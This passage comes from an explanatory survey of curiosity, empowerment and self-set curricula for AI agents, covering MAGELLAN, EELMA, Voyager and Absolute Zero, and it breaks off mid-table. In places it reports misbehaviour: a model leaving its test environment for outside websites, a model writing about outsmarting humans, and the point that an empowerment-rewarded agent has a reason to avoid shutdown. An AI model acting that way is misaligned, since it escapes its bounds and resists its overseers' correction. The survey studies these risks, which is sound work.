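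The researchers compared MAGELLAN with several other ways of choosing goals. One picked goals uniformly at random. Online-ALP kept a separate record of recent results for each goal. EK-Online-ALP instead pooled recent results within five groups of goals, including one for impossible goals. The researchers had defined these groups using their knowledge of the environment. They left out two methods that regularly stop training to test the agent, because the tests require too many extra episodes. In a shorter trial of 50,000 training episodes, testing five groups this way took about 500,000 extra episodes. MAGELLAN's estimates were about as accurate as those of the methods that used the researchers' groups, and it needed no extra episodes.

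In runs of 500,000 training episodes, repeated with eight random seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach a 90% success rate on every kind of goal. Online-ALP never mastered the carnivore goals. EK-Online-ALP, which used the expert-defined groups, learned faster than MAGELLAN because its random draws picked a group first and so rarely landed on an impossible goal.

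The estimator also worked on new goals, with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assigns a success rate of 0 to any unfamiliar goal. The estimator overestimated success on goals involving carnivores, where its error was 0.30. When the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN adapted about as well as the expert groups if the agent was making progress at the time. If the agent had stopped making progress on all goals, MAGELLAN's estimates didn't help it find the next goal to work on, and the expert groups did better.

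The agent got beyond growing plants only when the estimator could adjust its representation of goals, rather than keeping the language model's original one.

MAGELLAN shows that an agent can choose experience for its learning value from thousands of options, at least in a small and orderly world. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising to real settings. The preference for instructive goals comes from a selection rule that the researchers wrote, while the agent's policy earns reward only for succeeding at the goal it receives. This separation is useful because a policy rewarded for absolute progress could earn more by losing a skill and learning it again.

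### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Several recent methods add a curiosity bonus when training language models to reason. A typical one is *Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (CDE), whose bonus has two parts, according to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026). One part is larger when the model gave its own answer a low probability, and the other is larger when several networks that estimate the expected reward disagree. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) matches the methods CDE and i-MENTOR with random network distillation, and CD-RLHF with the intrinsic curiosity module. INTUITOR does almost the opposite of adding a curiosity bonus, using the model's certainty about its answers as its only reward.

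If the bonus is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the model neglects the task. According to the survey, most methods fix the bonus's weight in advance, but the best weight for one task or stage of training may not suit another.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, objects to calling such methods curious. CDE measures how unusual the model's own output is, whereas the older rewards measured how well an agent could predict its environment. According to the paper, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep what it learned after the context is gone.

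A bonus for unusual answers can usefully make a model try more approaches to a mathematics problem, but it doesn't reward the model for choosing a task that would teach it something about the world. This distinction matters here, even though the dispute is partly about the word "curiosity".

Amayuelas and colleagues give examples of systems that have such a reason. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language about how its environment works, chooses actions to test them and revises them. Prediction error was the best reward for this system, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, then searches for hypotheses where that confidence changes most. This change is a form of information gain, though people still supply the data.

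An agent can also use curiosity more simply, without a bonus. When the agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* is uncertain about an unfamiliar phone app, it looks up outside information and writes a reference card to reduce its uncertainty in future.

### Agents that want only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, much like Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward.

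Orseau's agent assigns a probability to each possible history of actions and observations, and it prefers histories it considered improbable. This works well in a deterministic environment, because anything the agent can't predict is something it has yet to learn. But randomness gives it the noisy TV problem. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by using information gain as the agent's utility. They prove that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never escape.

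In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested simplified versions of both agents in small mazes. One tile in each maze dispensed rewards at random. When the agents knew the layout and only had to find that tile, agents of the older kind stayed there once they found it, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. In a maze with an unknown layout, an agent that sought information gain came across the tile early, ignored the rewards and explored over 90% of the maze within 440 steps.

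In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau argued that knowledge has an advantage over reward as a goal because an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its environment. The hedonistic agent described earlier would give itself a goal that is always satisfied. A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by arranging its own observations, since it already knows what it will see. Orseau wasn't completely sure, but thought knowledge might be the only interesting goal with this property.

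The argument holds for an agent that measures information correctly. The agent Orseau proposed in 2011 did not, and he conceded that staring at a badly tuned television could count as a kind of self-delusion. A goal that resists faking can also still be unsafe for others, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to avoid an experiment because it would harm someone.

### An agent that has to try everything

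In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent can be guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible only if it explores a dangerous amount.

They consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and never gets to restart. Its value $V$ is a weighted average of its future rewards. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

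$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is its history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of its own policy and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best possible policy from that point. This is a modest standard in one respect. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which following a fixed procedure for a set number of steps would have at least some minimum chance $\varepsilon$ of causing it.

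The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps meeting a situation in which it could press a red button, but it stops pressing the button for good after ten times. A second environment could be identical except that the eleventh press leads to perfect rewards forever. The agent would have the same experience there, so it would also stop after ten presses. It would then repeatedly fall short of the best possible value by a definite amount, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of presses and for any longer procedure that a computer could follow. The agent must therefore press the button, and try every such procedure, infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up.

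If each try has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened after $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With a 1% chance per try, the event has a more than 99% chance of happening within 500 tries.

One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent will eventually be destroyed unless it loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost every such opportunity incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. One of these is BayesExp, which, like Orseau's later agent, explores in bursts to gain information.

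The theorem doesn't specify when any of this will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents without the guarantee. AIXI, for example, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the uncertain action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it at once is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, its estimate of that chance rises to about 99%. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so it should stop.

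The agent that stops exploring might never find something better, and it accepts this because it expects to lose more by exploring than it would gain. The same reasoning applies in the Bayes-adaptive problems discussed earlier, where an agent explores without any bonus for novelty. Where some mistakes are permanent, the theorem is a reason not to aim for guaranteed optimality in every environment. It gives no reason to think that a language model trained with a modest curiosity bonus will eventually destroy itself, because such a model, like the agent that stops, doesn't have that guarantee.

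Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions when it needs to explore. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous experiments, and it may never find good options that the mentor wouldn't try.

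### Curiosity and usefulness from outside

An agent with a built-in curiosity reward and an agent that learns as a means to other goals would often make the same choices. In the three guessing exercises, both could choose the unfamiliar program, the curious agent because its accuracy is improving and the other because it expects to work on that program later. Both would also move on once there was little left to learn. Designers make the two even harder to tell apart when they adjust a curiosity bonus until it improves performance on tasks.

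A reward for learning progress can lead an agent to acquire knowledge that is easy to learn but has no use. For example, if the agent could learn to predict the order in which an office's lights go out, the reward would give it a reason to do so. An agent that valued learning only as a means to other goals would ignore the lights unless they affected its work.

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a more direct test for built-in curiosity. A tester offers the agent actions that are about equally good for its task, checks whether it prefers the more informative one, and then removes the intrinsic reward to see if the preference disappears. This would work on a system like MAGELLAN, which chooses most of its goals by estimated progress after the early part of training. The test is less conclusive for a language model that had a curiosity bonus only during training, because there is no bonus left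 to remove and any preference the bonus produced is in the weights. The tester would have to train a second model without the bonus and compare the two.

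## Rewards for influence over the future

A designer could reward an agent for being able to control an office's lights, rather than for learning to predict when they go out. Empowerment measures this kind of control as the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Unlike Turner and colleagues' measure of power, empowerment is defined without reference to any goals.

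Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a general rule for an agent with no particular task, and their rule amounts to keeping its options open. They observed that money, high status among chimpanzees and a large choice of moves in Othello all let whoever has them do more. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

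### Counting what an agent can bring about

The definition of empowerment uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone presses one of four buttons at random. If each button lights a different lamp, seeing the lamp reveals which button was pressed, which is 2 bits of information. If two buttons light a red lamp and the other two light a green one, the lamp gives only 1 bit. If all four light the same lamp, it gives none.

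For an agent, the buttons are sequences of $n$ actions and the lamp is the state it senses afterwards:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the actions, $S_n$ is the state after the last action, and $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. If each action sequence always leads to one particular state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in $n$ actions.

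Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring squares.

| Starting square | Steps | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| In a corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In the open | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. An agent rewarded for empowerment would leave the corner. If a strong wind carried the agent to a random square whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero, no matter how many squares it visited.

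The agent must also be able to sense its effects for them to count toward empowerment. In the open, it can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could see and push, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now affect the box's position as well as its own. If the agent couldn't see the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits.

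A dead agent has zero empowerment, so Salge and colleagues say the measure provides a natural drive to avoid death. By the same reasoning, an AI agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to avoid shutdown. But in some environments the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. In a maze of 100 squares, for example, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere.

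### Does empowerment reward learning?

According to Salge and colleagues, empowerment is meant to help an agent find good states once it knows how its environment works, not to make it explore. If an agent has high empowerment but knows little about its environment, empowerment gives it no reason to explore, whereas a curious agent would explore.

The original measure also doesn't account for skill, because it counts every sequence of actions the agent could physically perform, including those it doesn't know how to use. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

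Suppose an agent can reach four rooms freely, while twelve more are behind a door with a four-digit code. It has enough time to type a code and walk to any room. Some of its possible action sequences include the right code, so by the original measure it can reach 16 rooms and has 4 bits of empowerment, whether or not it knows the code.

Effective empowerment is a later variant that uses the actions an agent actually takes. The table compares the two measures, ignoring the tiny chance that the agent guesses the code.

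| | Before learning the code | After learning the code |
|---|---|---|
| Original empowerment | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Effective empowerment, if the agent visits all the rooms it can enter equally often | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Effective empowerment, if the agent always goes to the same room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A reward for effective empowerment can therefore give the agent a reason to learn the code, but also a reason to vary what it does. An agent that learned the code to do one job behind the door, and did only that job, would gain nothing by this measure. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that maximising this kind of information requires randomness, which an agent pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

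An agent could also estimate its own empowerment from what it knows. Before learning the code, it would consider all 10,000 possibilities equally likely, so its estimate would be barely above 2 bits. After learning the code, its estimate would be 4 bits. Klyubin and colleagues note that knowing more about the present situation never lowers this kind of empowerment. However, the agent would look for the code only if it could predict that learning it would raise the estimate. If it considered only what it could do with its present knowledge, it would see no value in a note with the code on it.

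New equipment can raise even the original measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* describes two ways for an agent to become more empowered: moving somewhere better, or changing its sensors and actuators. If the locked door had no keypad, a key card would let the agent reach twelve more rooms. For a coding agent, the original measure already includes every command it could type, so training its weights would add nothing, but connecting it to a new database would raise the measure.

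An agent's influence can conflict with its learning. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's plasticity as, roughly, how much its observations can affect what it does. This definition makes plasticity equal to the environment's empowerment over the agent. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment can be in tension, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. But plasticity in this sense includes any reaction to an observation, and most reactions don't produce lasting learning.

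### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical for most LLM agents, because the number of possible texts is enormous and the same situation can be described in many ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that estimates effective empowerment from records of an agent's behaviour:

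$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[\, I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t) \,\right]$$

This is the mutual information between the agent's action $a_t$ and a later state $s_*$, averaged over the states $s_t$ that the agent encounters under its policy $\pi$. The method picks the later state at random, with nearer ones more likely.

EELMA turns what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw later into lists of numbers. It then trains two scoring systems to pick out the real later observation from among observations from other runs. One uses only what the agent saw at the time, while the other also uses its action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence. EELMA estimates this influence as the average difference between the two scores, without using any information about the agent's goals or rewards.

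The researchers first tested EELMA on two text games in which they could calculate effective empowerment directly: a grid with boxes, and Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between three rods. EELMA's estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Varied wording could still make the estimates inaccurate. In one Tower of Hanoi test with reworded descriptions, the average estimate was 0.025 bits, while the true value was 0.295.

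Effective empowerment rose with the agent's ability, even when the game stayed the same. When the model reasoned step by step before acting, its empowerment was 0.19 bits in the grid and 0.29 in Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.01 and 0.09 without reasoning. Letting the agent remember its previous three steps, instead of none, raised its empowerment in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4. The original measure would not have shown these differences, because the possible moves were the same.

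Song and colleagues then tested agents on more realistic tasks in WebArena, which uses copies of websites. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Empowerment correlated strongly with task reward on three kinds of site (0.83 to 0.94) but not on the shopping site, where the researchers think reasoning about prices was the bottleneck. Across all four kinds of site, the correlation was only 0.39.

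Some agents had influence that didn't help them complete the task. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test called τ-bench, larger models had more empowerment on airline tasks, but smaller ones had more on retail tasks. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

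In one experiment, the locked door was a login page. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 when it couldn't. Typing a valid username or password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects error in the estimate.

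Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. They suggest using the measure as a first screen for actions that give an agent much more control, such as gaining access to a restricted system. GPT-4o had to log in to do its task and got no reward for empowerment, so its logins aren't evidence that it sought influence for its own sake. But they show that an agent trained to maximise effective empowerment could be rewarded for learning a password even if no task required it. The researchers think training language models on this measure is promising, but warn that it could encourage unsafe exploration or attempts to game the measure.

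### Empowering the user instead

A designer can also reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. The assistant then doesn't have to work out what the person wants, because giving them more control over what happens next lets them pursue their own goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) developed a practical way to train such assistants using effective empowerment, but tested it only with simulated people.

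*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants. These assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the predictable code and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

Their method, Empower, takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point and uses a language model to judge how predictable the rest is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that is predictable enough:

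$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}$$

The program so far is $\ell_{1:n}$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next $i$ tokens. The threshold $\eta$ sets how much uncertainty is allowed. At 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability of at least about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 50%, the first three together have a probability of 91%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 46%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

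This relates to empowerment because writing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the finished program. Uncertainty about what they will write next sets an upper limit on how much information that choice can carry into the future, but the choice may carry less. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

The researchers trained assistants on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another model, Gemma-3-27B, which then simulated the programmer on 554 new problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the best alternative they tried.

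In another study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One used Empower with a looser threshold, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
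| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

Participants also more often rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops its suggestions at the right point. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because it didn't compare the assistant with another trained one that made similarly short suggestions. It also didn't measure whether participants had more influence over their programs.

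Empower doesn't reward the assistant for increasing its own abilities. An assistant that aims to empower its user could still value learning as a way to do that. For example, knowing a programmer's habits would help it predict routine code. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent, but they say their own methods don't pose this risk.

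### Whose influence, and over what

Helping one person gain control can take it away from others. Salge and colleagues describe situations in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns designers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximise, and notes that changing a sign in the objective would produce an assistant that minimises empowerment instead.

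Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant that helps one user affects a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a small grid, in which boxes could block the user and the bystander from reaching their goals. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

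| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered by empowerment-maximising assistant | Bystander disempowered by goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants was rewarded for harming the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it in place because the user never needed to go there.

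Empowerment was the safer objective when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-based assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, which gave it less reason to intervene.

These rates are harder to interpret because the baseline is a random assistant, which may free a trapped bystander by accident. Each pair of rates comes from the same layouts, though, so the results still show that an assistant's objective matters as well as its capabilities.

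The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. It is also unclear how much weight each person should get, and an assistant in a busy place may not know what every bystander can do.

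Even with only one person involved, an assistant can give them control over the wrong things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either make all four goals reachable or give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories, or 9 bits. If the robot makes the goals reachable, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore gives them the board, and they can't achieve any of their goals. Counting only the final states, as in the grid example, leads to the same choice, with 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the goals.

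Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider measuring how much a person's results reveal about their goal. This measure ignores the useless switches, but it doesn't track whether the person gets what they want. In one of their examples, a person with two possible goals achieves the one they want 90% of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's result, the person never gets what they want, but the results reveal just as much about their goal as before.

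The measure that separates these cases is how likely the person would be to achieve each goal if they pursued it. To use it, a designer has to list possible goals, which is part of what maximising empowerment was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures would by itself be a safe objective for an AI system.

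## Agents that set their own tasks and store skills

An agent instructed to seek new abilities can do so without any reward for curiosity or influence. Because of their training, language models can identify roughly what a beginner should learn first, so a designer can use one to suggest the agent's next exercise. This produces a self-set curriculum, a sequence of practice tasks that the learner chooses or generates itself. Many of these agents also keep a skill library of procedures they have written.

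### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an influential early example, an agent that plays Minecraft. In this video game, players have no fixed goal and gather materials to make increasingly advanced tools. The agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and never changes the model's weights.

GPT-4 chooses each task. Its prompt lists the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed or failed. The stated goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the world's best player. The next task should be novel and interesting but not too hard, so an agent that starts in a desert might collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. The prompt rules out building shelters, which would keep the agent in one place, and tasks such as placing torches, because the agent has no vision and couldn't check the result.

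GPT-4 then writes a short program to do the task, and the game runs it. If the program fails, the next prompt includes any error messages and reports from the game, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is done and, if not, suggests changes. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task and can try this one again later.

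The system adds each program that passes the check to the skill library. A cheaper model writes a description of the program, and the system turns the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new task, the system finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match a rough plan for the task and adds those programs to the prompt. New programs can use old ones. For example, the program for making planks runs the one for mining a log if the agent has no wood.

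In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents in the comparison. It made wooden tools about 15 times faster than AutoGPT, the only one of those agents to make any tools. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the library was useful elsewhere. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before, with up to 50 rounds for each. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts. Each agent attempted each task three times, and all three attempts succeeded unless marked otherwise.

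| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without a library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | Failed | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

With the library, Voyager needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds, and the library also helped a different agent. A program stored by one agent can therefore benefit others, like the shared lesson in the example of 100 copies.

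The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. Without the self-check, Voyager found 73% fewer items. Without the library, it made good progress at first and then levelled off. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, but this exaggerates the benefit of letting the model choose, because random tasks are often impossible for a beginner. A fairer comparison is a curriculum written by a person, which also did worse than GPT-4's. GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, such as telling the agent to make a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

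Voyager looked for new abilities because it was prompted to. It was also prompted to write reusable programs, on the grounds that later programs would build on them. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could recognise which tasks were worth learning from, but it gives no evidence that the model would have looked for such tasks without being prompted.

*Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) compares self-improving agents by who controls the learning. It counts a decision as the agent's own if the agent makes it while learning, even if people told it to make such decisions. By this standard, Voyager decides what to learn, but its designers decided how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar expect agents with more control to keep improving for longer, although they say this needs systematic testing.

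A model with vaguer instructions can choose much less useful tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent a persistent memory file and let it set its own tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. It explored nearby files only when its prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It sometimes forgot to record a finished task and repeated it in the next run. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the researchers describe its behaviour without measuring it. They suspect that the model chose badly because it had not been trained to choose tasks.

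### Training a model to write its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to write programming exercises and then solve them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, it might see a program and its output and have to find an input that produces that output. A computer runs the program to check the answer, so the system needs no exercises or solutions written by people.

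The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For writing an exercise, its reward depends on how often it can solve it:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of successes in eight attempts. The reward is 0.875 for an exercise the model solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and 0.125 for one it solves seven times. The reward is 0 for an exercise the model solves every time or never, because the model would probably learn little from it.

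The formula seems to favour the hardest exercises that the model can solve at all, but these are risky to propose, because all eight attempts may fail. If the model has a chance $p$ of solving an exercise, the average reward for writing it is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 0.29 for an exercise with a 5% chance of success, 0.50 for one with a 50% chance and 0.10 for one with a 90% chance. The maximum is 0.65, at a chance of about 26%, so the model does best by writing exercises it solves about a quarter of the time.

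Unlike the learning-progress rewards described earlier, this reward measures difficulty rather than improvement. An exercise that the model could only answer by guessing among four options would earn about 0.65 however long the model practised, which is a version of the noisy TV problem. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. They also ban ready-made tools for generating random numbers and scrambling data, but a program could still contain its own scrambling procedure.

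This training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though the model had practised only on programs. The best earlier model of this size and type, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6.

Rewarding the model for its choice of exercises made a fairly small difference. In a separate comparison, a general-purpose version of the model scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 after training with rewards only for its solutions, and 46.8 with rewards for its exercises too. So the model gained 5.6 of the 7 points without being rewarded for the exercises it wrote. Showing the model its past exercises and asking for something different mattered more, as the score was 43.8 without this step.

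Absolute Zero directly rewarded a model for setting itself instructive tasks, whereas SEAL rewarded a model for how it studied passages that people had chosen. Absolute Zero used the same weights to write and solve the exercises, so a preference for hard but solvable tasks might carry over to a released model. The tests measured only how well the model solved problems, so they can't show whether this preference carried over.

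One version of the system, based on Llama-3.1-8B, generated reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems still need oversight. A passage like this is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence about how the training affects a model's goals.

Some newer systems give the model less choice over its tasks. In *ANCORA* (2026), where a model practises writing programs that a computer can prove correct, the surrounding software decides whether the next exercise should be harder or easier, and the model only writes it. In *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026), the designers set the difficulty by prompting the model for mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students would solve.

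### Compiling skills into a network

As an agent's goals become more complex, each goal takes more actions to reach, and an agent that learns each one from scratch eventually stops making progress. Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) address this in *HERAKLES* by turning sequences of familiar skills into single new ones. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

The agent uses a language model to break a goal into subgoals and a much smaller network to carry them out with basic actions such as moving. The language model can choose only subgoals that the network already achieves reliably, according to a separate estimate of the network's success rate.

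For example, the goal might be to take wood to a lake, when the network has already learned to collect wood and to reach the lake. At first, the language model has to choose those two learned goals in turn. If the agent succeeds, the system joins all the basic actions into one record and trains the network on it as an example of the whole goal. Once the network can take wood to the lake reliably, the language model can choose this as a single step in a longer plan.

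The training also favours long skills by reducing the value of a reward each time the language model makes another choice before earning it. The language model still handles goals too complex for the network.

Voyager stores each skill as a program that people can read, test and delete, whereas HERAKLES stores skills in a network's weights, which makes them faster to use but harder to inspect. The HERAKLES agent also controls less of what it learns, because its goals come from a list prepared in advance and it chooses only how to break each one up. A method such as MAGELLAN could choose which goals to practise.

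### How much choosing can save

These experiments change several things at once, so they can't show how much a learner gains just by choosing what it learns from. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) answers this question mathematically for a learner that can ask a teacher to demonstrate how to solve a problem.

In the usual method, the teacher demonstrates how to solve every problem in the training set. If the learner already solves 99% of problems, about 99% of the demonstrations are for problems it would have solved anyway. In the new method, the learner tries each problem first, a checker marks its final answer, and the learner requests demonstrations only for the problems it got wrong. It then trains a new model on those demonstrations, combines that model with the earlier ones, and repeats the process. Each round removes a fixed fraction of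 the remaining errors.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's target error rate, and let $d$ measure how many different models it has to choose between. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the usual method needs $d/\varepsilon$ demonstrations and the new one needs $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The table compares the two for $d = 100$.

| Target error rate | Demonstrations without choosing | Demonstrations with choosing |
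|---|---|---|
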